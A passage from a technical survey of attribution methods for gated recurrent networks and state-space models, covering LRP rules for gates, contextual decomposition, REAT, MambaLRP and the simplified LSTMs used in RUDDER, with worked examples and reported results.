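$$A_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big)$$

Each row of $A_t$ is one set of weights over the inputs, and Ismail and colleagues averaged the resulting mixtures into a single vector in their experiments. Every early input then has a direct route to the last step that bypasses the forget gates. When they used the mechanism for only the last ten steps, saliency reached further back than in the plain LSTM but still vanished eventually.

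Their most persuasive test used brain scans. The networks had to identify which task a person was performing from a recording that ended with a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet when the LSTM's features were ranked by saliency, more than 70% of the top tenth fell in that period. Removing this tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the features that were most salient in the network with input-cell attention lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM must therefore have relied on features that ranked too low in its own saliency map, and the altered network's attributions described it better. This shows only that attributions transfer coarsely between the two networks, since any map that highlighted the task period would probably have beaten one that highlighted the rest period.

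Input-cell attention requires training a new network, and the explanations it gives are primarily about that new network. Its performance was also uneven. When the position of the block varied between series, its accuracy was 77.6%, while an LSTM with attention over its hidden states reached 100%. Ismail and colleagues tested only saliency, as the simplest representative of the gradient methods, so their results don't show how badly Integrated Gradients or LRP would do on the same networks.

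### LRP and the credit for a product

A gate multiplies a signal, and gradient methods disagree about how to divide a product. Layer-wise relevance propagation settles the question by rule. It treats the output score as the relevance of the output neuron and passes it back one layer at a time. If $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ sends to neuron $j$ in the layer below, then

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

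Under the conservation rule, each neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of the inputs sum to $F(x)$. Constant (bias) terms are an exception, because the relevance assigned to them is not passed on.

When neuron $k$ computes a weighted sum of activations $a_j$, the ε-rule divides its relevance in proportion to the summands:

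$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon_k + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

If the summands are 3 and −1 and the relevance is 2, the shares are 3 and −1. The small number $\epsilon_k$, which has the same sign as the sum, matters when the summands nearly cancel. With summands of 3 and −2.9 and a relevance of 1, the shares would be 30 and −29. Setting $\epsilon_k = 0.1$ halves them to 15 and −14.5, which sum to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost.

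A gated signal has the form $p = \sigma(v_g)\tanh(v_s)$, where $v_g$ and $v_s$ are the weighted sums that enter the gate and the signal. This is a product, not a sum, so the ε-rule doesn't apply. Arras and colleagues compare four rules for dividing its relevance $R_p$. The last column gives the shares for $R_p = 1$, $v_g = 2$ and $v_s = -1$.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
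| All to the signal | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional | $\frac{v_g}{v_g + v_s} R_p$ | $\frac{v_s}{v_g + v_s} R_p$ | 2 and −1 |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert v_g \rvert}{\lvert v_g \rvert + \lvert v_s \rvert} R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert v_s \rvert}{\lvert v_g \rvert + \lvert v_s \rvert} R_p$ | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Half each | $0.5\, R_p$ | $0.5\, R_p$ | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance, so conservation is no reason to prefer one over another. The proportional and absolute rules oddly base the gate's share on $v_g$ rather than on how open the gate is. At $v_g = 0$ the gate receives no relevance, although it is half open. At $v_g = -5$ it lets through less than 1% of the signal, yet with $v_s = 1$ the absolute rule gives it five sixths of the relevance.

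The original case for giving everything to the signal was that the designers of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information and not to be information themselves. Arras and colleagues add an argument from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that derives LRP rules from Taylor expansions. They model the relevance of the product as

$$\hat{R}_p(v_g, v_s) = \kappa\, \sigma(v_g) \tanh(v_s)$$

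with a constant $\kappa$ that makes the model match the actual relevance at the given input. The framework then looks for the nearest point where this function is zero and expands around it. A sigmoid is never zero, so the function can vanish only at $v_s = 0$, and the nearest such point is $(v_g, 0)$. Moving from there to the actual input changes only the signal, so the gate's first-order term is zero. The signal's term is $\kappa\, \sigma(v_g)\, v_s$.

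The decomposition is exact only if this term equals the whole relevance, $\kappa\, \sigma(v_g) \tanh(v_s)$. The two are equal if the hyperbolic tangent is replaced by the identity or a ReLU, and approximately equal if $v_s$ is small. At $v_s = 2$ the term is about twice what it should be, because $\tanh(2) = 0.964$. For standard LSTMs, the argument therefore supports giving the relevance to the signal, but the amount has to be set by requiring conservation. If the signal also passes through a sigmoid, as in some simplified LSTMs, the function has no zero, so the argument fails.

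In terms of paths, giving all the relevance to the signal is like moving the gate to its final value before the signal leaves zero. This version of LRP therefore gives no relevance to a word that acts only through gates. When "but" closes the forget gate, for example, the rule correctly reduces the relevance of the words before it but gives "but" no credit for the change. This version still did far better than the other three in sentiment and arithmetic tests.

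### Saturated gates

The derivative of a sigmoid is $\sigma(v)(1 - \sigma(v))$, which is 0.25 at $v = 0$ and 0.007 at $v = 5$ or $v = -5$. A gate that is almost fully open or shut therefore has a derivative near zero, however much it affects the output. In the toy function $\sigma(5x_1)\,x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a zero baseline, $x_1$ moves the gate from half open to almost fully open, $x_2$ is the signal, and the output is 0.993.

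| Method | $x_1$ (opens the gate) | $x_2$ (signal) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 0 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Gradient × Input counted an ordinary product twice, but here its attributions sum to 1.03, close to the output, because saturation removes most of the gate's share and so most of the double counting. Gradient × Input can therefore agree closely with LRP on networks whose gates are almost fully open, although neither method shows that the output would halve without $x_1$. Integrated Gradients recovers part of the gate's effect, but its value for $x_1$ is still modest because the gate opens mostly early on the path, where the signal is small.

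### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed a method for LSTMs that avoids derivatives and can score whole phrases. Contextual decomposition splits the cell state and the output at every step into two parts:

$$c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c, \qquad y_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The $\beta$ parts come only from the chosen phrase, and the $\gamma$ parts involve at least one word outside it. After the last step, applying the classifier's weights to $\beta_T$ gives the phrase's score.

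To carry the split through a gate, the method has to divide the value of a nonlinear function among the terms inside it. Like the Shapley value, it averages over all orders in which the terms could be added. For two terms,

$$L(v_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(v_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(v_1 + v_2) - \tanh(v_2)\big]$$

With $v_1 = 3$ and $v_2 = 1$, the function is saturated at 0.999, and its derivative is only 0.001. The method still gives the two terms 0.62 and 0.38, which add up to the output. The method handles sigmoids the same way. When one of the terms is a bias, Murdoch and colleagues always add it first because this improved their results.

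The input gate and the cell input are now both sums, so multiplying them produces cross-terms. The method counts a product of two phrase terms, or of a phrase term and a bias, towards the phrase. Any product that involves another word goes to $\gamma$. Suppose two words contribute 2 and 1 to the gate and 3 and 1 to the cell input, so the product is $(2+1)(3+1) = 12$. The first word scores $2 \times 3 = 6$ and the second scores $1 \times 1 = 1$. The remaining 5 comes from their interaction and is credited to neither. The split into $\beta$ and $\gamma$ is exact for any one phrase, but the separate words' scores generally don't add up to the prediction.

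The method also treats forgetting as an interaction. If a later "but" lowers the forget gate, the method assigns the reduction to $\gamma$, and the earlier clause keeps the score it would have had under the gate's other terms. LRP instead reduces that clause's relevance. The method doesn't decompose the output gate as it does the other gates. It multiplies both parts by $o_t$, so no word gets credit for opening the gate. Murdoch and colleagues found that decomposing this gate didn't improve the results.

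They tested contextual decomposition on LSTMs trained on film reviews and Yelp reviews. Of the five methods compared, it was the only one that gave "favorite" a positive score in "used to be my favorite". They also looked for film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition scored 0.74, Gradient × Input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

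This test compares attributions with human labels for phrases, which may not match how the LSTM uses those phrases. If the network discounts a positive opening clause after processing "but", a low attribution for that clause may be faithful. The comparison with word coefficients from logistic regression has the same weakness, since the coefficients come from another model. On the film reviews, contextual decomposition correlated with these coefficients at 0.76 and Integrated Gradients at 0.72. On Yelp, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.47, and an older decomposition method scored higher, at 0.56. Integrated Gradients was also difficult to set up. Murdoch and colleagues used sequences of full stops as baselines and rescaled the scores for each review, but numerical problems still made about 6% of the Yelp results unusable.

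### Additive decomposition

REAT, a method from Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, returns to the idea of following information through the forget gates. It assumes that every step keeps a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the old state and adds something new:

$$y_t = \alpha_t \odot y_{t-1} + n_t$$

The contribution of word $t$ is the new part, reduced by all later forgetting. With $w$ for the weights that turn the final state into the score,

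$$R_t = w \cdot \Big[(y_t - \alpha_t \odot y_{t-1}) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \alpha_k\Big]$$

One forward pass supplies everything the formula needs. A phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores.

The update rule is exact for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM with two gates and a single state, $y_t = u_t \odot y_{t-1} + (1 - u_t) \odot g_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the update gate $u_t$. An LSTM has a separate cell state, so Du and colleagues approximate $c_t$ by $y_t / o_t$, which ignores the hyperbolic tangent and gives $\alpha_t = f_t\, o_t / o_{t-1}$. The approximation is poor when the cell is saturated. At $c_t = 3$, for example, it gives 0.995. Also, $\alpha_t$ is meant to be a fraction but can exceed 1. If the forget gate is 0.9 and the output gate rises from 0.4 to 0.8, $\alpha_t$ is 1.8.

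Even in a GRU, only the update rule is exact. The new part $n_t$ depends on both the previous state and the current word, but REAT attributes all of it to the current word. If "not" changes what "good" adds to the state, REAT attributes that change to "good". Arras and colleagues also leave out this dependence on the previous state when they derive the forget-gate product.

REAT's scores always sum to the network's score (apart from any bias in the last layer), but they would do so for any choice of $\alpha_t$, because neighbouring terms cancel. Setting $\alpha_t = 1$ gives a naive version that ignores forgetting and is just as complete. Du and colleagues compared the two on 142 film reviews with two parts joined by "but". They deleted the part with the higher score and recorded the average fall in the predicted probability:

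| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Naive version | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |

Accounting for forgetting clearly helped on these reviews. The advantage over Gradient × Input is largest on the LSTM, where REAT is only approximate, and is too small on the GRU to mean much with 142 texts. Reviews with "but" suit a method built around forgetting, so the results may not carry over to other texts.

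### Gated state-space models

A state-space model is a recurrent network whose state update is linear once its coefficients are fixed. Mamba, the best-known recent example, computes these coefficients from the current token:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The entries of $\bar{A}_t$ lie between 0 and 1. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) expands this recurrence for Mamba-2, a later version, and finds that the weight of position $j$ in the output at position $t$ contains the product $\bar{A}_{j+1} \cdots \bar{A}_t$, which is again the forget-gate product. A learned step size $\Delta_t$ controls the decay. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) describes this step size as a forgetting gate that repeated inputs can bias towards faster forgetting.

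Unlike an LSTM's gates, Mamba's coefficients depend on the layer's current input and not on the previous state, so the assumption Arras and colleagues had to make holds within a single layer. It fails across layers, because the inputs to a deeper layer already mix information from several tokens.

The product doesn't always favour recent tokens. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) computed the weights between positions in the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B. The weights were fairly even in early layers but concentrated on the first token in deep layers. The formula allows this because a small step size at the later tokens leaves the product close to 1. But the weights describe how one layer mixes its vectors, and a large weight doesn't show that the first token mattered for the prediction.

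Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted LRP to the architecture. They began with Gradient × Input and looked for the places where it violates conservation. They found three:

- Mamba's activation function, $\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, is itself a product of the input and a gate. The fix treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.
- The coefficients $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so the recurrence also multiplies input-dependent quantities. The fix holds all three at their values for the given text.
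- A separate gate multiplies the output of the recurrence, which doubles the relevance. The fix sends half to each factor.

In code, this means excluding the constants from differentiation and then computing Gradient × Input as usual, with one forward and one backward pass.

Holding the coefficients constant is the same as giving all the relevance to the signal. The half-each rule applies only to Mamba's output gate, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that it worked better than treating one factor as constant. The rule has a poor record on LSTMs, but its effect depends on where it is applied. At an LSTM's forget gate, it would halve the relevance on the direct route through the cell at every step, leaving 0.1% after ten steps. Mamba's output gate is applied only once per layer. Its values also aren't confined to the range between 0 and 1, so it fits less well with the idea that a gate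 merely lets content through.

The fixes made a large difference in an ablation test on film reviews. The test removes words from the least relevant up and from the most relevant down, and takes the difference between the areas under the two curves of the model's score. Higher values are better, and a random order scores about zero. On the smallest Mamba model, with 130 million parameters, the results were:

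| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.078 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.857 |
| MambaLRP without the fix for the recurrence | 0.577 |
| MambaLRP without the fix for the output gate | 1.721 |
| MambaLRP without the fix for the activation function | 1.943 |
| MambaLRP | 1.978 |

Most of the gain comes from the recurrence, where the coefficients change with every token.

To see how far back relevance reaches, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had the same model continue 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the relevance for each new token fell on the last few tokens before it, but some relevant tokens were much further back, anywhere in the document. In one case the model completed an album's release date as 1972, and the relevant tokens included dates that appeared earlier in the text. In a stricter test, the researchers hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences and asked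 a larger Mamba model to retrieve it. The passkey appeared in only one place, so a correct answer had to come from there. The tokens to which MambaLRP assigned the most relevance matched that place accurately at all three context lengths tested.

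## How was the LSTM simplified for attribution?

LRP, contextual decomposition and REAT are attempts to better divide the output of an unmodified LSTM. Changing the LSTM itself can also reduce the sources of error in that division. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues did this in *RUDDER* (2018) for reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

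### Attributions as rewards

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. In the Atari game Bowling, a turn can last more than 200 frames, and the agent gets its points only at the end, so it can't directly tell which of its moves steered the ball into the pins.

RUDDER trains an LSTM on complete runs of a task, called episodes. The LSTM predicts each episode's return, the sum of its rewards, from the sequence of states and actions. An attribution method divides this prediction among the steps, and each step's share becomes the agent's reward for that step.

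Arjona-Medina and colleagues also derive the ideal division. Let $q(s_t, a_t)$ be the return that the agent can expect on average after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The average reward for step $t$ should then be

$$q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

An action that raises the expected return by 10 earns 10 at once, and an action that changes nothing earns 0.

Bad attributions can slow the agent's learning, but they don't change which behaviour is optimal. The new rewards still add up to the original return, because a correction after the last step makes up for any error in the prediction. Since rough attributions may be good enough, an agent's success is only weak evidence that its attributions were accurate.

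Plain derivatives are unsuitable in the view of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, because they measure the effect of a slight change in an action and miss what the action contributed. They consider Integrated Gradients, LRP and a simpler method that uses no derivatives. In the simpler method, the LSTM predicts the final return after every step, and each step gets the resulting change in the prediction:

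$$h_t = F(x_1, \dots, x_t) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

These differences always sum to the last prediction, apart from a constant for the prediction before the first step.

### The LSTM for Integrated Gradients

An appendix to RUDDER describes LSTMs with fewer working parts for use with these attribution methods. The one for Integrated Gradients changes the six standard equations through eight assumptions:

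- The forget gate is always 1. Stored content never fades, so the product of forget gates that shrinks early attributions is also 1.
- The output gate is always 1. The network can no longer hide what a cell contains and release it later.
- The output function $h$ is $a_h \tanh$, with $a_h$ equal to 1, 2 or 4. This fixes the range of the cell output but removes none of the curvature.
- The cell-input function $g$ is $a_g \tanh$, with the same choice of factors. This limits how much a single step can add or subtract, and again the curvature remains.
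- The cell input receives only the current input, so $U_z = 0$. Earlier steps can no longer change the content that a later step offers to the cell.
- The input gate receives only the outputs of other memory cells, so $W_i = 0$. The current input can't open or close the gate that it has to pass through, which leaves it a single route into the cell.
- The input gate has a negative bias, typically between −1 and −5. Without signals from other cells, the gate is then between 27% and 0.7% open. This reduces drift, a slow rise or fall of the cell state over many irrelevant steps.
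- The cell state starts at zero. There is no initial content to account for, and everything in the cell comes from the sequence.

The result is

$$z_t = a_g \tanh(W_z x_t + b_z), \qquad i_t = \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = a_h \tanh(c_t)$$

The equations in the appendix differ from its list in two places. The cell input uses a sigmoid instead of a hyperbolic tangent, and the input gate includes $W_i x_t$, although that connection is listed as removed. Arras and colleagues later printed $U_i y_{t-1}$ for the gates of their closely related cells, which matches the list.

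The choice between tanh and sigmoid matters more, because a cell can subtract from its memory with tanh but can only add to it with a sigmoid. The list is probably right about tanh, since its account of drift includes a fall in the memory content, which a sigmoid would make impossible. The appendix also describes a cell for LRP that uses a sigmoid, with a negative bias on the cell input to stop the memory from filling up by itself. The list for Integrated Gradients has no such bias. But it justifies one of its assumptions by what LRP would do, so the Integrated Gradients version evidently includes text from the LRP version, and the sigmoid may have come from there too.

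Even with tanh, the simplified cell is far from linear. The activation functions at its input and output are still nonlinear, and the cell still multiplies the input gate by the cell input. Integrated Gradients therefore still has to average derivatives along a path and divide the credit for that product between its two factors. The main gain is that no later step can multiply everything already in memory by a new factor. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give this as their reason for removing the forget and output gates.

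### Three cells for LRP

Arras and colleagues, a group that included several of the RUDDER researchers, presented three simplified cells for LRP in 2019:

| | Nondecreasing memory | Markov memory | No gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell input | $z_t = a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z)$ | $z_t = a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z)$ | $z_t = a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z)$ |
| Input gate | $i_t = \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i)$ | $i_t = \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i)$ | none |
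| Cell state | $c_t = i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1}$ | $c_t = i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1}$ | $c_t = z_t + c_{t-1}$ |
| Output gate | $o_t = \sigma(U_o y_{t-1} + b_o)$ | none | none |
| Cell output | $y_t = o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t)$ | $y_t = a_h \tanh(c_t)$ | $y_t = a_h \tanh(c_t)$ |

None of the three has a forget gate, so none can erase its memory. In the nondecreasing cell, the sigmoid also makes every contribution positive. LRP becomes unstable when positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and inside this memory they never can. With no forgetting, and no relevance for the gates, the earlier formula for a step's share of a single cell's final relevance $R$ reduces to

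$$R_t = \frac{i_t z_t}{\sum_k i_k z_k}\, R$$

The drawback is that the cell can't record evidence against what it represents, so the network needs another cell for that, with a negative weight in the output layer. Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive the same formula and warn of inconsistencies, because the network may use its gates while LRP assigns them no relevance.

A memory cell that can only increase also drifts upward when it receives no signal. Suppose $a_g = 2$, all biases are zero, and the input and the other cells contribute nothing. Each step then adds $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ to the cell, and after four steps the output tanh reaches 0.96. With a bias of −4 on both the cell input and the input gate, a hundred steps add only about 0.06. Arras and colleagues therefore recommend negative biases for both.

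The nondecreasing cell can still hide information, because its output gate can stay shut while the memory fills and open many steps later. The output then jumps at a step that contributed no content. The Markov cell has no output gate, so it can't delay its output. It is named after the Markov property, which a process has if its present state contains everything from the past that matters for its future. Arras and colleagues use the term because later inputs can neither erase nor mask what the cell has stored. The cell's equations are the same as those in RUDDER for Integrated Gradients, except for the connection to the input gate.

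In both cells with an input gate, the gate depends only on the cells' output from the previous step. In "not good", the word "not" can therefore change the gate for "good", but unlike in an ordinary LSTM, "good" can't affect how much of its own content enters the cell.

The gateless cell also loses word order. Its final state is the sum of the $z_t$, and each $z_t$ depends on only one input, so a network with one layer of these cells gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score. Arras and colleagues claim that even this architecture can solve sequential problems, because cells can learn different biases and specialise on different time steps. Under the equations as given, this can work only if the input itself encodes the time step, since a bias has the same value at every step.

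### A gateless example

For example, a gateless cell could have $z_t = \sigma(4x_t - 3)$ and output its cell state without the final tanh. With the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, each 1 adds $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ to the cell state and each 0 adds $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$, so the output is 1.557. Four zeros would give 0.190. With four zeros as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes $0.731 - 0.047 = 0.684$ to each 1 and nothing to each 0. The attributions sum to 1.367, the difference between the two outputs.

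Without a forget gate, both 1s get the same attribution, however many steps lie between them. A constant forget gate of 0.5 would halve the first 1's contribution to the cell three times, reducing its attribution to $0.684 \times 0.5^3 = 0.085$, while the last 1 would keep 0.684. The smaller attribution is correct, because the cell has lost seven eighths of the first 1's contribution. Removing the forget gate makes the attributions equal by changing the network, but it doesn't make Integrated Gradients more accurate.

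Other methods divide the output of the gateless cell differently:

| Method | Each 1 | Each 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.684 | 0 | 1.367 |
| Occlusion | 0.684 | 0 | 1.367 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.786 | 0 | 1.573 |
| Difference of predictions | 0.731 | 0.047 | 1.557 |
| LRP (ε-rule, with $\epsilon = 0$) | 2.924 | 0 | 5.848 |

Occlusion agrees with Integrated Gradients because the steps add up without interacting. Gradient × Input differs because the sigmoid is still curved. The difference of predictions compares each step with no step, whereas Integrated Gradients compares a 1 with a 0. Only the difference method therefore counts the 0.047 that a 0 adds. RUDDER's formula for Integrated Gradients spreads the baseline output evenly over the steps, which adds $0.190 / 4 = 0.047$ to each and makes the two methods agree exactly.

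The LRP result comes from the bias. Arras and colleagues say that the gateless cell "perfectly redistributes the relevance across the input sequence". This is true for the cell inputs $z_t$, which LRP gives exactly 0.731 and 0.047. But to get from $z_t$ to $x_t$, LRP also has to split the relevance between the two terms of $4x_t - 3$. When $x_t = 1$, the terms are 4 and −3, so the input gets four times the relevance of $z_t$ and the bias gets minus three times. The negative bias limits drift, but it also brings back, one layer down, the cancellation that the positive cell input was supposed to prevent. RUDDER's version of the rule leaves the bias out of the split. In this example it gives each 1 the expected 0.731, but for a 0 it divides zero by zero.

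Adding a tanh at the output causes a further difference between the methods. The output becomes 0.915, and the four zeros give 0.187. Integrated Gradients still gives each of the two 1s 0.364. The difference of predictions gives 0.624 to the first and 0.237 to the last, because the first has already moved the tanh's input past the steep part of its curve. So even without gates, the methods can differ on whether an early step mattered more than a late one.

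### The Moneybag experiment

Arras and colleagues tested LRP on the Markov cell in a small game. An agent moves left or right along a line, where it can collect a Moneybag and several Coins. Coins count only if the agent already has the Moneybag, and the whole reward comes at the end of the episode. At every step, the LSTM received four binary features: one for the Moneybag, one for a Coin and one for each move. It learned to predict the episode's return.

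The network solved the task with its input gate. It stored the Moneybag in memory, and this signal opened the gate of a cell that counted Coins. When Arras and colleagues applied the signal-take-all rule, under which gates receive no relevance, LRP highlighted the Coins but assigned no relevance to the Moneybag. With the proportional rule or the half-each rule, relevance flowed back through the gate, and LRP detected both the Moneybag and the moves that led to it. A small amount of relevance remained in the cell, mainly at the input gate of the first step. In an episode where the agent collected Coins but never the Moneybag, LRP correctly assigned no relevance to the Coins.

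The formula $m(k_1 + k_2 + k_3)$ imitates the task's predicted return, where $m$ is 1 if the agent has the Moneybag and 0 otherwise, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are the values of three later Coins. If the agent has the Moneybag and each Coin has value 1, the predicted return is 3. Signal-take-all gives 1 to each Coin and 0 to the Moneybag. Half-each gives 0.5 to each Coin and 1.5 to the Moneybag, as does Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Occlusion gives 1 to each Coin and 3 to the Moneybag, which sums to twice the return. Giving the Moneybag 0 is the least useful result for a learning agent, because no Coin is worth anything without the Moneybag.

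Arras and colleagues showed relevance for individual episodes, not averages, and they did not train an agent on the resulting rewards. But the Moneybag gets zero relevance in every episode, because signal-take-all never credits an event that acts only through a gate. The simplification also makes such events more likely to matter, because only the input gate still lets one step change how the cell treats another.

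The rules also ranked in the opposite order from their ranking on ordinary LSTMs, where signal-take-all had done best. Arras and colleagues changed both the task and the network, so it is unclear which caused the reversal. Either way, a rule that works on one kind of LSTM, ordinary or simplified, may fail on the other.

### Can more cells make up for the missing gates?

Arras and colleagues conclude that the simplified LSTM can "potentially" solve the same problems as a standard one, although it may need more memory cells. They leave the study of its representational power to future work and report no comparison of the two on the same task. RUDDER's main experiments don't make this comparison either, because they test RUDDER against other learning algorithms.

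The claim is false for a single layer of gateless cells when the order of the inputs matters, because each cell computes a sum that doesn't depend on their order. Adding more cells to the layer doesn't change this. For example, such a network can learn to add two numbers but not to subtract the second from the first.

The Markov cell can use order, as the Moneybag experiment shows, but its memory only fills up. Suppose someone keeps pressing a light switch, and the network has to output 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. An ordinary LSTM can rewrite the same cell after each press. In the Markov cell, every output $y_k$ starts at 0, never falls and never exceeds $a_h$. If the output layer is linear with weights $w_k$, each change of the prediction from 0 to 1 or back uses up part of this limited range, and the number of changes can't be greater than

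$$a_h \sum_k |w_k|$$

Ten cells with $a_h = 1$ and weights of 1 or −1 therefore allow at most ten changes. A longer series of presses needs more cells or larger weights, and no fixed network of this kind can handle arbitrarily long series. The claim is plausible for tasks that accumulate evidence, such as counting Coins, and for sequences of limited length, but it doesn't hold when the network has to keep revising what it has stored.

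### What the experiments used

RUDDER describes a cell for Integrated Gradients in its appendix but reports no results with it. The paper uses differences of predictions for the three artificial tasks in the main text and for the Atari games. It uses LRP only for an additional task in the appendix, with an LSTM of five nondecreasing cells.

They preferred differences because Integrated Gradients and LRP use information from later in the episode, which makes the reward for an action depend on what happens afterwards. In the Moneybag formula, Integrated Gradients gives the Moneybag 1.5 if three Coins follow and 0.5 if only one does, even though picking it up was equally sensible in both cases. Such rewards vary a lot between episodes, which slows learning. With differences, the Moneybag would get the value the LSTM predicts for it at the moment of the pickup. This requires an LSTM that predicts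 the return accurately after every step, not only at the end, so in the Atari experiments the training objective included the error at every step.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues removed gates from their LSTMs, although the difference method treats the LSTM as a black box and doesn't need a simplified cell. The LSTM for the artificial tasks had no forget gate or output gate. The Atari LSTM had 64 cells and closely followed the design for Integrated Gradients, with a tanh in the cell input, no forget or output gate, and an input gate that received only recurrent signals and started with biases around −5. Unlike that design, it had no tanh at the output, so $y_t = c_t$. They removed this tanh to help the cells count rewards linearly, which also avoids the order effect that the tanh causes in the gateless example.

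RUDDER learned the artificial tasks much faster than its competitors. In one of them, only the first two moves matter and the reward for them comes at the end. With a delay of 6 steps, RUDDER needed 730 to 1,000 episodes, depending on the variant, and the fastest competing method needed about 4,000. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed 1,050 to 1,160 and the fastest competing method about 36,000. On the 52 Atari games, RUDDER ended with the higher score in 29 and the baseline, a standard algorithm called PPO, in 23. RUDDER scored 192 to PPO's 56 in Bowling, where the reward is delayed, but only 15,068 to PPO's 32,383 in Hero.

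We can't use these scores to judge how well a simplified LSTM explains an ordinary one, because RUDDER has no ordinary LSTM to explain. It explains the return predicted by the simplified LSTM, and it matters to the agent whether the steps with high attributions led to the reward in the game.

An attribution can be faithful to the LSTM and still miss the step that led to the reward. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key to open a door, and every later state includes the information that it has the key. The LSTM can then predict the reward from the last state alone, and a faithful attribution will credit that state rather than the pickup. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the LSTM the differences between consecutive states, where the key shows up only at the step when the agent takes it. On Atari, the LSTM received full frames as well as differences,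 and explaining away still occurred in Double Dunk. They blame most of RUDDER's failures on the LSTM, including false rewards in Hero and overfitting to the first levels of Qbert.

Later work has mostly used RUDDER as a baseline. Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment*, adopted the idea of redistributing rewards but wrote their own version because the published code didn't fit their agent. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, still used the reduced cell, building a RUDDER baseline from a 16-unit LSTM with the forget and output gates disabled, again with differences of predictions. In his task, the agent decides at the first step whether to repair a watch and learns 50 steps later whether that was the right choice. Over 20 runs, the baseline took an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the task, while Selvakumar's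 own method took 1,532. His method uses statistical tests to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control. This is feasible here because the state consists of a few fully visible numbers, so the result doesn't show that the reduced LSTM would also be slower on tasks where such tests are impossible.

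## Does making a network linear make attribution exact?

Attribution methods disagreed even on the gateless LSTM cell, because its activation functions are curved. In a network without curves or products, the disagreement disappears. Suppose the score is $F(x) = \sum_i a_i x_i + b$ with constant weights $a_i$. The derivative with respect to $x_i$ is then $a_i$ everywhere, so Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients (IG) from a zero baseline and occlusion all give the same number:

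$$x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = a_i x_i, \qquad (x_i - 0) \int_0^1 a_i\, d\alpha = a_i x_i$$

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) = a_i x_i$$

Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline give $a_i x_i$ too. They also prove that removing any group of inputs changes a linear score by exactly the sum of the group's attributions, which is a stronger property than completeness. No method can achieve this for the review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful". Removing either word alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so each would need an attribution of zero, but removing both changes the prediction.

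A fully linear network is a poor model of language because it adds up a fixed contribution for each word at each position, so "not" can't change what "good" contributes. Researchers have therefore made networks only partly linear, by training recurrent networks with a linear state update, freezing the nonlinear parts of a transformer at their values for one text, or removing the normalisation steps from trained transformers.

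### Networks trained with a linear state update

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed every activation function from the state update of a recurrent network. Each character of the alphabet has its own matrix $W$ and its own bias vector $b$, and the current character determines which pair the network applies to its state:

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

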